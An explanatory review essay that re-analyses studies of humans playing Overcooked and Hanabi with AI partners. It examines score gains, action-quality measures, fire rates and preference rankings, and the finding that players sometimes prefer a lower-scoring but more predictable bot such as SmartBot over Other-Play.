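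The researchers set the AI to make about 2.5 moves per second, or 3.5 in Quick, to match a natural human pace. Players who typed their messages, unlike those who spoke, could pause the game, which gave them extra time to think and may have affected the scores.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now old models, so their results do not show how well today's language models would perform. The study is still useful because it reports scores, action counts and preferences from both phases in enough detail to check them against each other.

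### How large was the gain in score?

These are the average scores in the competition phase, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Kitchen | Full | Fast-model-only | Slow-model-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 114.4 (19.4) | 92.5 (21.7) | 80.9 (29.1) |
| Partition | 100.3 (36.4) | 57.7 (37.9) | 33.0 (27.1) |
| Bottleneck | 130.3 (19.7) | 103.8 (30.6) | 102.4 (35.6) |
| Quick | 117.2 (45.3) | 71.2 (50.2) | 60.8 (48.5) |
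| Average | 115.6 | 81.3 | 69.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe the full agent's scores as about 50% higher. Its average score over the four kitchens is 42% higher than the fast-model-only agent's and 67% higher than the slow-model-only agent's. The 50% figure is a fair summary, but the gain varies widely between kitchens. Over the fast-model-only agent, it is 24% in Ring and 74% in Partition.

With 15 players per kitchen, even a large lead is uncertain. In Quick, the full agent led the fast-model-only agent by 117.2 − 71.2 = 46 points. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

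√(45.3²/15 + 50.2²/15) ≈ 17.5 points

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 10 to 82 points, or from less than one extra soup to about five in a 100-second game.

The same people played with both agents, so the true interval is probably narrower. Researchers could calculate it from each player's pair of scores, but not from the averages alone.

The full agent's lead is clearer when all four kitchens are combined. It is ahead by 2.6 to 3.1 standard errors in each kitchen, and its average lead is 34 points, with an interval of roughly 22 to 47, so there is little doubt that teams did better with it. The fast-model-only agent's lead over the slow-model-only agent is much less certain. It averages 12 points, or about 1.8 standard errors by the same rough method, and is close to zero in Bottleneck.

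### Counting useful actions

To explain the scores, Liu and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's actions was valuable:

valuable-action ratio = valuable actions of one type / all actions of that type

Chopping an ingredient is valuable if an uncooked order needs it and no chopped piece is already waiting for that order. Cooking is valuable if an order still needs cooking. Serving is valuable if the soup matches an open order. Another measure, the fire rate, is the share of rounds in which at least one pot caught fire.

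| Agent | Chop | Cook | Serve | Fire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.828 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| Fast-model-only | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.850 | 0.059 |
| Slow-model-only | 0.569 | 0.755 | 0.273 | 0.118 |

The full agent never served a soup that nobody had ordered, while nearly three quarters of the slow-model-only agent's servings were useless. Both slowness and bad judgement worsen the ratio, because it depends on when an action takes effect. An agent may pick up the right soup but arrive after the order has expired.

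The figure of 0.273 was probably calculated from very few servings. The slow-model-only agent's ratios are 0.00 in Ring, 0.67 in Bottleneck and 0.20 in Quick, and it could not serve in Partition. The smallest whole numbers that fit are 0 of 3, 2 of 3 and 1 of 5, which add up to 3 of 11. The actual counts could be a multiple of these.

In Ring, this agent apparently never served a soup that anyone had ordered, yet its teams averaged 80.9 points, so the humans must have done all the useful serving.

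#### A partly circular measure

The measure has a problem, because two of the agents chose their actions with the help of very similar rules. The researchers had given each macro action a value by hand. Chopping has a value of 0.5 if the ingredient needs chopping and 0 if it doesn't. Cooking a soup that an order needs has a value of 0.54, and serving one has a value between 0.58 and 1. The full and fast-model-only agents choose the action with the highest total of

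log(probability from the language model) + α × (hand-set value)

where α controls how much the hand-set value counts. The main text defines an action as valuable if it has a positive value when the agent carries it out. The appendix words the definition separately, in terms of open orders, but the conditions are almost the same as those behind the hand-set values.

The slow-model-only agent had no such help, because GPT-3.5 did not supply the probabilities that the calculation needs. The full agent had more help than the fast-model-only agent, because its α rose once it had carried out the human's command, while the fast-model-only agent's α stayed at the lower setting. The three agents therefore rank in the same order by valuable actions as by how strongly the rules steered them.

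Liu and colleagues tried to give the slow-model-only agent the same help by asking GPT-3.5 to write out a probability for each action. This made the agent about 50% slower and lowered its score in a scripted test, which is a good reason to leave the rules out, but the comparison is still uneven.

The ratio still has some meaning despite the circularity, because a soup that nobody ordered earns nothing, whatever rule the agent followed. But a high ratio partly shows that the rules worked, so it is weak evidence that the full agent's language models had better judgement.

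The ratio also doesn't account for what the human asked for. If a player tells the AI to chop tomatoes that no order needs, an agent that obeys scores worse. This is the tomato problem again, since using the ratio assumes that the player wants only points.

Players may also dislike a valuable action. For the Leiden master's thesis *Working Easier or Working Harder*, Jiaxin Zhang (2026) had 27 people play Overcooked with a GPT-3.5 teammate. When the AI served a dish that one player had just put on a plate, the player complained, "AI steals my order." By Liu and colleagues' definition, serving that dish would be valuable as long as its order was open.

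#### Where the fires happened

The fire rates do not fit the design of the study. With 60 volunteers each playing one competition round with each agent, there are 60 rounds per agent. One fire in 60 rounds is a rate of 0.017 and two fires are a rate of 0.033, so no whole number of fires gives the published 0.029.

All three rates fit 68 rounds, with 2 fires for the full agent, 4 for the fast-model-only agent and 8 for the slow-model-only agent. The figures for the separate kitchens show where the extra rounds may come from. The fire counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

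| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Partition | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |
| Fast-model-only | 0 | 0 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 20 |
| Slow-model-only | 0 | 0 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 20 |

The rates in Partition are consistent with 15 rounds. The rates in Quick, 0.05 and 0.10, are possible with 20 rounds but not 15. Some people may have played extra rounds, or the analysis may have included extra people. If the score table also includes 20 rounds in Quick, the confidence interval for the lead in Quick narrows to roughly 15 to 77 points.

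The full agent's lower overall fire rate comes entirely from Partition, where it had no fires and the slow-model-only agent had seven. That difference is unlikely to be chance. In Quick, the slow-model-only agent had the fewest fires. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the full agent was safer in Partition, but not that it was safer in general. Players can't change places in Partition, so the human may find it harder to rescue a soup when the AI is late.

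### Net preference

Both research teams turned the rankings into net preferences. If N people rank the agents, and N_A of them place agent A above agent B while N_B place B above A, then

net preference for A over B = N_A/N − N_B/N

If nobody ties the two agents, a net preference of 50% means that 75% of players preferred A and 25% preferred B, and a net preference of 30% means a split of 65 to 35. With ties, a net preference of 50% could also mean that half the players preferred A and the other half had no preference.

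The same net preference is stronger evidence when it comes from more players. With 60 players and no ties, a net preference of 30% means a split of 39 to 21. If players had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A net preference of 20% means a split of 36 to 24, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

In the tomato study, only 12 people ranked the agents in each kitchen. At least 10 of them would have to prefer the same one of two agents to reach the usual threshold for significance, a net preference of 67%. If one person reversed their preference, the net preference would change by 17 percentage points. Calling an agent the "favourite" in a single kitchen therefore makes the ranking sound much more reliable than it is, although the rankings in four of the five kitchens pointed the same way.

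Liu and colleagues report that players preferred the full agent to each of its rivals by a net 30% or more in both phases. Its lead over the slow-model-only agent was about 50% in the competition phase. Players also preferred the fast-model-only agent to the slow-model-only one by about 30%, even though the difference between the two agents' scores is uncertain. They may have preferred it because they waited less time for an answer.

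### Six questions and perhaps one impression

After each phase, players ranked the agents overall and on five other questions: how effective they were at completing dishes, how much they helped, how quickly they acted on commands, whether their chat messages were correct, and whether their actions matched those messages.

The full agent ranked first and the fast-model-only agent second on all six questions. On the two chat questions, with both phases combined, the full agent's net lead over each rival was more than 20%. The fast-model-only agent led the slow-model-only agent by about 20%. With 60 people, leads close to 20% are weak evidence, because the same person's answers in two phases are not independent.

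The fast-model-only agent surprisingly got higher marks for correct messages than the slow-model-only agent, which used the more capable GPT-3.5. In a scripted test, the fast-model-only agent talked about a burning pot when no pot was on fire, and it announced that a soup was almost ready after someone had already served it. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher marks mainly to the slow-model-only agent's delays, which players mentioned in their feedback.

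A late message can be wrong by the time the player reads it, because the kitchen has changed. If this happened, players were right to rate the agent's messages as less accurate. But they may also have given an annoying partner lower ratings on everything, including accuracy. When players rank the agents in the same order on six questions, it is hard to tell whether they judged each quality separately or answered every question from one overall impression. Researchers could check the accuracy ratings against the log by counting how many messages were true when they appeared.

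### What changes between the phases

The full agent's lead over the slow-model-only agent was largest in the competition phase. Players may have valued the full agent more once they were playing for points, but other things also changed in that phase and could explain the result.

The full agent's average end-to-end response time to the human fell from 1.9 seconds in the preparation phase to 1.0 in the competition phase, and the slow-model-only agent's fell from 9.2 to 6.9. Liu and colleagues mention that participants' network conditions varied. Players may have liked the full agent better in the competition phase partly because it responded faster.

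The competition phase also always came second. By then, players knew the game and the agents better, and they probably remembered their first ranking when making the second. No comparison group continued exploring instead, so we cannot tell how much of the change in preferences came from the instruction to score well and how much would have happened with time alone.

Players may also have practiced more with some agents than others in the preparation phase. "At least one round" allows someone to play five rounds with one agent and one with another. People might spend longer with a partner they enjoy or can't figure out, and practice with that partner then raises their score in the competition phase. Liu and colleagues do not report how many preparation rounds people played with each agent. Yu and colleagues set no time limit, so their study has the same problem.

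A fixed number of preparation rounds would solve this, but players could no longer follow their curiosity, which was the reason for letting them explore. As a compromise, players could choose the number of rounds, and researchers could record it and check whether the agents that people explored longest also scored or ranked higher.

Some studies use unlimited practice to teach people the game. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 participants could practise for as long as they liked in one of two kitchens to learn the controls, the task and the rewards. They then played three kitchens in a row with each AI partner and filled in one questionnaire about that partner. This practice makes the scores less dependent on beginners' mistakes, but it does not test how an agent copes with a playful human.

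Knowing the score can also influence which partner players prefer. Strouse and colleagues' players compared two partners right after earning money with them. A preparation phase should weaken the link between points and preference, because players haven't been asked to score points yet. It doesn't remove the link, since Liu and colleagues' game shows the score in a corner of the screen. Only Yu and colleagues collected all their rankings before the competition began, so their rankings are better evidence of what players think of a partner when points matter less.

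A single competition round per agent, as in Liu and colleagues' study, also lets luck strongly affect the rankings. In Quick, the standard deviation was 45 points or more with every agent, or about two or three soups. A player who had a bad round with the best agent would have had good reason to rank it lower. Yu and colleagues' six competition games per agent average out more of this luck, but they also give players more time to learn an agent's quirks and to tire.

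Even a long preparation phase lasts only minutes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 people played a cooperative quiz game with 16 AI agents and were still learning over four tournament rounds, which took about two hours. The researchers suspect that over weeks people might either become overconfident in the AI after good experiences or learn more precisely when to trust it. A half-hour Overcooked session, including both phases, is too short to show which would happen.

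### Newer language models with human partners

Later studies that paired people with language-model teammates mostly dropped the free exploration of partners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, tested four agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. Participants first played an unscored trial and a scored game on their own. They then played two games of about two minutes with each agent, in random order, aiming for the highest score each time. Participants spent the same amount of time with each agent, but had not played with any of them before these games.

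The researchers' full agent reasons about what the human is trying to do, and a second version lacks this ability. The other two agents use ReAct and Reflexion, two common ways of organising a language model's reasoning. After checking the data, the researchers kept results from 68 university students, 36 in one kitchen and 32 in another. Each agent earned 4 points for a first place in a preference ranking, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last.

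| Agent | Score, kitchen 1 | Preference points, kitchen 1 | Score, kitchen 2 | Preference points, kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 111.5 | 101 | 160.6 | 89 |
| Without reasoning about the human | 103.2 | 91 | 152.0 | 95 |
| ReAct | 99.0 | 88 | 115.0 | 63 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 80 | 119.7 | 73 |

In kitchen 2, players did not prefer the highest-scoring agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like partners who work more, since the preferred agent did 62% of the work and the full agent did 59%.

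These differences are too small to support the explanation. The lead in preference is 6 points among 32 people, an average of 0.19 places in the ranking. The full agent leads in score by 8.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 8. The contributions differ by 3 percentage points, with standard errors of 2 and 3. It would be safer to say that the two agents tied on both score and preference, and that both did clearly better than ReAct and Reflexion in this kitchen.

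In *DPMT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) reused three of Liu and colleagues' kitchens and compared their own agent with the 2024 one. Their agent uses the stronger GPT-4o to infer what the human knows, prefers and intends, and a smaller model to choose the actions. Thirty people practised with simple rule-based agents in all three kitchens, then played with four language-model agents in random order. This practice taught them the game without favouring any of the tested agents.

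Players rated the new agent between 4.02 and 4.07 out of 5, and the 2024 agent between 2.78 and 3.22. The new agent also had the highest average score in every kitchen. But the task allowed no communication, so the 2024 agent received no commands, although Liu and colleagues had built half of it to understand and answer them. The comparison shows which agent is the better partner when players can't communicate, and a player who likes to give instructions might prefer the 2024 agent.

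Researchers have tested newer models in Overcooked without human partners. In *NestRL* (2026), GPT-6.1 played with the same preset partners that the researchers used to test their trained agents. It chose high-level skills such as chopping and delivering. When the researchers let language models control each step, the models often failed even at jobs that one cook can do alone. Llama 2 had needed a script for the same reason.

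## Equal scores and unequal preferences in Hanabi

In most of the Overcooked studies, people preferred the partner with whom they scored more, so they may have been judging the score rather than the partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) found no clear difference in score between two partners, but people strongly preferred one of them. The researchers, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had expected the other partner to score higher and be preferred.

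### A bot with rules and a bot that learned

The preferred partner, SmartBot, follows rules that the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer wrote by hand. It averaged 23.0 points out of 25 in self-play, the best result of any rule-based Hanabi bot at the time. Siu and colleagues found no earlier test of it with people.

The other partner was a version of Other-Play, the learning method that Hu and colleagues had already tried with 20 board game players. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest value of

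average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so what one player sees as red may be blue to the other. A private code such as "a red hint means discard your oldest card" fails under this training, and the agent learns to do without it.

Siu and colleagues mention that some Other-Play agents still use a private code in which a colour hint means "discard your fifth card". If any colour will do, the code works just as well after the colours are shuffled, but a human partner would have to watch many games to guess it.

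### Six games and three kinds of survey

Twenty-nine adults took part by video call, in sessions of 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After one game to get used to the software, each person played three games in a row with one bot, then three with the other. They did not know which bot was which, and the researchers counterbalanced the order.

Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50. Most players therefore had little money at stake in any one game, unlike Strouse and colleagues' players, who earned ten cents for every soup.

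The participants answered three kinds of survey:

- After each game, they rated twelve statements from 1 to 7, in random order. Some were favourable ("The agent and I have good teamwork") and some were not ("I do not trust the agent").
- After each block, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was.
- At the end, they compared the two bots on eight questions, from 1 for a strong preference for the first bot to 7 for a strong preference for the second.

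The final comparison involved only two bots, but the first bot's games could be an hour or more in the past.

### Why a missing difference is not a tie

Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of the bot on the score (p = .709). If the two bots were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 71% of the time. This does not prove that they were equally good, because a small study with noisy scores will often produce a high p-value even when one bot is better.

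Siu and colleagues do not report the average difference in score between the two bots, but some of their other figures allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the study could have missed. They added up each person's three scores with each bot and calculated the gap between the two totals. The ten largest gaps ranged from 17 to 57 points, so the other 19 people had gaps of 17 or less. With gaps of this size, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is roughly two to three points per game in either direction.

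A real two-point advantage for either bot could easily have gone unnoticed. A six- or seven-point advantage, like Other-Play's lead over a self-play bot in Hu and colleagues' test, would probably have shown up. "Equal scores" is therefore shorthand here for "no large difference".

Researchers can show that two partners are practically equal by deciding in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say one point, and then checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within one point of zero. Here, even narrowing the margin of error to one point would have taken at least four times as many people.

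### People improved during the session

Scores were higher in the second block of games than in the first (b = 5.28, p = .009), and they may also have risen from game to game within a block (b = 2.96, p = .061). Siu and colleagues interpret both results as learning.

The partner changed between the blocks, so people must have learned something that carried over from one bot to the other. They could have been learning the software, the game itself or how to play with bots in general. They evidently needed more than one practice game to learn it, even though most considered themselves experienced players.

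The figure of 5.28 is not necessarily the average gain in points, because Siu and colleagues used a statistical model in which the factors can change each other's effects. For example, practice may help more in the first game of a block than in the third. Depending on how the researchers coded the factors, the figure for one factor can describe only the case where the others are set to zero. The same caution applies to the p-value of .709 for the bots, which is another reason to want the plain averages.

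Counterbalancing spreads this practice effect evenly over the two bots when results are averaged over all 29 people. It does not correct any one person's result, because each person played in only one order.

### SmartBot won every comparison except workload

At the end of the session, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it more and felt that it understood them better. They considered it the more reliable partner and the better Hanabi player, with a better understanding of the game. All seven results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Answers to the eighth question, about which bot caused more mental workload, were split.

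The judgement that SmartBot was the better player is odd, because the scores gave no clear evidence of it. The ratings after each game were also only weakly related to the score. Agreement with "The team is playing well" had a correlation of 0.28 with the score, so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in the answers. Ratings of how well the bot was playing had no significant correlation with the score. People use rating scales differently, which explains some of this, but players were clearly judging something besides points.

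The number of people who preferred SmartBot is less certain. In a news article about the study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that all 29 participants reported a clear preference for it. The paper claims only that the average answer differed significantly from neutral, which could be true even if several people preferred Other-Play.

### Experts and novices disagreed about one bot

Siu and colleagues divided the participants by how strongly they agreed with the statement "I am experienced in Hanabi". They counted the 19 people who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the 10 who answered 5 or lower as novices. The label "novice" is a little misleading, because someone who answered 5 had slightly agreed that they were experienced.

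The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did. The researchers tested for this difference on five statements about how well the team was playing, teamwork, comfort, and whether player and bot understood each other's intentions. On four of them, the groups differed by more than one standard deviation, a large gap.

One person's three ratings, like the repeated games in the tomato study, are not independent evidence. The harshest correction counts each person only once, which divides the t values by √3. The four largest, originally between 5.1 and 5.9, fall to between 2.9 and 3.4, well above the threshold of about 2.05. The t value for "The team is playing well" falls from 3.55 to 2.05, right at the threshold. The split between experts and novices therefore looks real, at least among these 29 people.

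To explain this, Siu and colleagues draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts decide quickly by recognising typical situations. An expert who sees a familiar hint knows at once what it means and what should happen next, but that knowledge is of little use if the partner does something else. A novice has fewer expectations and may not notice when the bot misses a hint.

The scores do not show that expertise was less useful with Other-Play, though the researchers cite them as further support for Klein's explanation. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot (r = 0.25). The correlation with Other-Play was not significant (r = 0.19), but the difference between the two correlations is well within chance. The published p-value for SmartBot, .0023, is probably a misprint for .023, since a correlation of 0.25 over about 85 games gives a value close to .023. The case for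 Klein's explanation therefore depends on the ratings and on what people said.

### High scores with a disliked partner

Siu and colleagues describe four of the participants who preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with Other-Play. The totals in the table are for three games, so the maximum is 75. The last column runs from 1 (a strong preference for Other-Play) to 7 (a strong preference for SmartBot).

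| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | First partner | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 35 | Other-Play | 7 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | Other-Play | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | Other-Play | 6 |

Participant 20 averaged 23.3 points a game with Other-Play and 11.7 with SmartBot, yet stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. For comparison, pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

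Practice cannot explain the high scores with Other-Play, because three of the four people played with it first, when they had less experience. The order of play might explain part of their preference for SmartBot. They already knew the software when they played with SmartBot, so those games may have felt easier, and the games were also fresher in memory when they answered the final questions. But participant 19 played with SmartBot first and preferred SmartBot just as strongly.

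These four people show that a player can prefer the lower-scoring partner, but they don't show how often this happens. Siu and colleagues picked three of them for scoring 24 in a game with Other-Play, and the fourth for having the highest total over the whole session. Anyone chosen for an unusually good result with one bot is likely to have done worse with the other, partly by luck. All four also rated their experience at 6 or 7, which puts them in the group that liked Other-Play least.

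Luck matters a great deal over three games. Every game had a newly shuffled deck, and a team that loses its third life early may finish with only a few points. A total of 35 could come from three mediocre games or from two decent ones and a very bad one. A player who blamed the very bad game on the cards could reasonably expect SmartBot to do better next time. Their preference would then be a prediction about future games, and it might be right.

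The person with the largest gap scored 57 points more with SmartBot than with Other-Play. Since nobody can score more than 75 in three games, this person's total with Other-Play was at most 18, or six points a game. The next four largest gaps all favoured Other-Play. An average over 29 people hides these extremes, and "no difference in score" poorly describes what many of them experienced.

### Ignored hints and players who gave up

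Participants' comments suggest what was wrong with Other-Play. One person gave it several hints, which it failed to act on, and complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021) explains this kind of hint with an example. Suppose the 1 of some colour is on the table and your partner holds the matching 2. You point to the 2 and name only its number. The hint does not state the colour, but an experienced player understands that the card can be played now, because otherwise you would not have used a token on it.

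If your partner discards the card instead, the team has wasted the token and lost a useful card. The deck has only two copies of each 2, so if the other copy is discarded too, that colour's stack can never grow beyond 1. An expert sees this immediately, which may be why a single ignored hint can damage trust so much.

Siu and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in Other-Play's training, which prepares an agent for partners who have also been trained to play with strangers and will therefore avoid arbitrary codes. But human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong, so they arrive with shared habits that the agent did not encounter in training.

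This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it against the behaviour log. They could have counted how often each bot played or discarded a card after a hint that experts would read as "play this". Without such counts, we know that people felt Other-Play ignored their hints, but not how much more often it did so than SmartBot. Players may also remember one baffling move better than several sensible ones.

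The comments also show that low reported workload is not always a sign of a good partner. Some people reported low workload with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. One of them said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

If some players found Other-Play exhausting and others gave up on it, their answers would pull the average in opposite directions and could produce the split result. The NASA questionnaire has separate scales for effort and frustration, which could help distinguish a partner that was easy to play with from one that players gave up on, but Siu and colleagues left its results out of the paper for lack of space. The log could also help, because a player who has given up might give fewer hints or move faster without thinking.

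Giving up may also have lowered the scores. If people stopped cooperating with Other-Play and still did about as well with it as with SmartBot, it might have scored higher with people who kept trying. A human-AI team's score depends partly on how willing the human is to cooperate, so preference and score are not independent.

### Should the preference count?

The best argument for taking the preference seriously is that a partner can help only if people are willing to work with it. A session of six games is too short to show what happens when they stop. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the self-described experts gave up on Other-Play more often. Siu and colleagues point out that the first users of an AI system at work are likely to be experts in the job. If these experts switch the system off, it can't help them, however high it scored in tests.

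The argument from trust is more complicated, because more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. The researchers use a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Participant 20 scored twice as many points with Other-Play, so if they also trusted SmartBot more, their trust may have been misplaced. The finding that people trusted SmartBot more therefore helps predict which bot they would rely on, but it does not show that relying on it would be wise.

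People also had a practical reason to want a partner whose moves they could understand. In Hanabi, a player who knows why the partner gave a hint can choose the right card, and one who can predict the partner's next move can plan around it. Players are also more likely to notice and adapt to an understandable partner's mistakes. These benefits should eventually raise the score, but three games may be too few for that.

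The study gives weaker support to the broader claim that people prefer rule-based teammates to learned ones. Siu and colleagues tested only one bot of each kind, and the two differed in more than how they were made. SmartBot uses common human conventions, as Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) note in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. People may have liked SmartBot because it played as they did, and they might have liked a learned bot with the same conventions just as much. In the 2025 paper, a follow-up with 241 people, SmartBot and Other-Play got similar teamwork ratings, and some other learned bots were rated higher. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) found that students rated a rule-based Hanabi partner 3.7 out of 6 and a learned one 2.4. They used different bots, but their result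 has the same limitation.

The sample is another reason for caution. Two thirds of the 29 participants counted as experts, and experts disliked Other-Play most, so the average preference for SmartBot would probably have been weaker with more novices. This sample may be appropriate for judging a tool meant for experienced users, but not for judging a game that beginners will play.

The uncontrolled decks are a smaller problem. Siu and colleagues let the decks vary because they thought Hu and colleagues had used too few to cover the game well. Random decks do not favour either bot on average, but they make the scores noisier and the individual totals harder to interpret. Researchers could avoid both problems by using many decks and giving each bot the same ones, as Hu and colleagues did with their smaller set.

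The hardest question is what to do if people prefer a familiar partner that earns fewer points. In a game played for fun, they should have the partner they like. In a job where points stand for patients treated or accidents avoided, following a preference like participant 20's could do serious harm. It would make more sense there to find out what people dislike about the higher-scoring partner and change that, or to give them time to get used to that partner.

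Designers may not have to give up many points for familiar play. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a Hanabi agent to choose the move with the highest value of

Q(move) + λ × log p(move)

Q is the agent's expected score after the move, and p is the probability that a model that imitates human players would make it. A move that people almost never make has a very low log p, so the agent avoids it unless the expected gain is large. The number λ sets how large the gain must be.

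The researchers used the same principle to build models of human players and measured how much staying close to human play lowers the score. When they raised λ from 1 to 10, the average self-play score fell only from 22.66 to 21.81, while plain imitation of people averaged 19.72. The finished agent, which added a search for better moves during play, scored higher than human experts when each played with human partners they had never met. A bot that plays in a recognisably human way can therefore also be strong, and the trade-off between Other-Play's scores and SmartBot's style of play may be specific to these two bots.

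## Predicting which Hanabi partner people prefer

In their 2025 follow-up to the 29-person study, Siu and colleagues looked for measurements from AI-only games that would predict which partners people like. Testing a Hanabi bot with people takes hours, while two bots can play each other thousands of times, so such measurements would let researchers screen new agents before recruiting anyone. They also hoped the measurements might one day serve as a training reward, because an agent needs far more practice games than people could give feedback on.

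### From AI-only games to 241 players

The researchers first collected about 20 publicly available Hanabi agents and had every pairing play 125 games. They then used these games to calculate a set of measurements for each agent.

The researchers then chose eight bots whose measurements covered a wide range, and 241 people played with them. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, and knew them only as the "first bot" and "second bot". The researchers picked the two bots and their order at random, and analysed only the last three games with each. Players rated each bot after its four games. At the end they said which one they preferred, which they trusted more and which they understood more.

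Finally, Siu and colleagues correlated the AI-only measurements with the players' answers.

Eight agents can form 28 pairs, so about nine people compared any particular two. Each agent had about 60 human partners in all.

- SmartBot and a version of Other-Play returned from the earlier study.
- HolmesBot is a rule-based bot by the same programmer as SmartBot. It also reasons about its own hand.
- Any-Play is a learned agent whose training resembles fictitious co-play.
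- Off-Belief Learning supplied three agents. Level 1 acts only on the facts of the game and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. Each higher level assumes that its partner plays like the level below. People played with levels 1, 2 and 4.
- RandomBot picks any legal move at random.

### Scores, variety and three telling moves

Three of the measurements are average scores. With J and XP as defined for cross-play earlier, they are:

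- self-play: J(A, A)
- cross-play within a training method: the average of XP(A, A′), where A′ is another agent trained by the same method
- cross-play between methods: the average of XP(A, B), where B is any of the unrelated agents in the collection

Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. If p(m) is the share of the agent's moves that are of kind m, then

entropy = −Σ p(m) × ln p(m)

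A two-player game has 20 kinds of move, because a player can play or discard any of five cards and can hint at any of five colours or five numbers. An agent that always made the same move would have an entropy of 0, and one that made all 20 kinds of move equally often would have an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.00. Siu and colleagues also calculated an entropy for combinations of a move and the response to it.

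The remaining measurements count moves that are nearly always right or wrong. In game theory, a dominated move leads to a worse result than some other move, whatever the other players do. A dominant move leads to a better result than the alternatives. The researchers counted three:

- Discarding a card known to be playable (dominated). The red stack has reached 2, and hints have told you that your third card is the red 3. You throw it away.
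- Playing a card known to be unplayable (dominated). All five 1s are already on the table, and your partner has told you that your card is a 1. You play it and lose a life.
- Playing a card known to be playable (dominant). The table is empty and your partner has told you that your card is a 1. Any 1 will fit, so you can play it without knowing its colour.

The labels are a little too strict for real games. If your partner is about to discard the last green 4, it may be better to give a warning hint than to play your 1, which can wait a turn.

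### The best agent depends on the measurement

The table shows the AI-only results for the eight agents. The last three columns give each of the three moves as a percentage of the agent's moves.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, unrelated AIs | Action entropy | Discards known playable | Plays known unplayable | Plays known playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
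| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Off-Belief 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Off-Belief 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Off-Belief 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 13.1 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | – | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | – | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

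Off-Belief 4 scores highest in self-play but ranks fourth when paired with unrelated AIs. Other-Play and SmartBot score almost the same in self-play, but with unrelated partners Other-Play averages 16.4 and SmartBot 10.4.

The six-point gap may partly reflect the choice of partners. Of the 20 agents the paper lists, about 14 were trained with reinforcement learning and only five follow hand-written rules. SmartBot might have done much better in a collection with more bots that use human conventions. The 29 people in the study clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play.

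RandomBot almost never plays a card known to be unplayable, so it looks like the most careful agent by this measure. Siu and colleagues think it rarely has the opportunity because it loses so early. Dividing the number of these plays by the number of opportunities would correct for that.

Playing more cards known to be playable isn't always a sign of better play. Off-Belief 1 does this most, and it relies only on literal information. A bot that understands an implied hint may play a card before the card is known to be playable, and this measure probably doesn't count that good move.

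### What went with preference

The human-AI team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked the agent. Siu and colleagues describe self-play and cross-play scores as weak to moderate predictors. They found that preference was more strongly related to the variety of an agent's actions, its dominated and dominant moves, and its ability to play with other AIs. They conclude that designers should train agents to avoid moves that people may see as irrational, as well as to score points.

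The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human-AI score. Each person's score comes from only three games, so luck weakens any correlation with their rating, whereas the AI-only measurements are averages over hundreds or thousands of games. A fairer test would average each agent's scores across its 60 or so human partners, then compare that average with the agent's average rating.

The discards are also too rare to explain much directly. A player makes roughly 30 moves in a full game, or 90 in the three games that counted. At a rate of 0.5%, HolmesBot would discard a known playable card about once for every two human partners, and Other-Play, at 0.1%, about once for every eleven. So most people who played with these agents never saw the move. If it still predicts their preferences, that is probably because agents that make it also have other faults that people notice more often.

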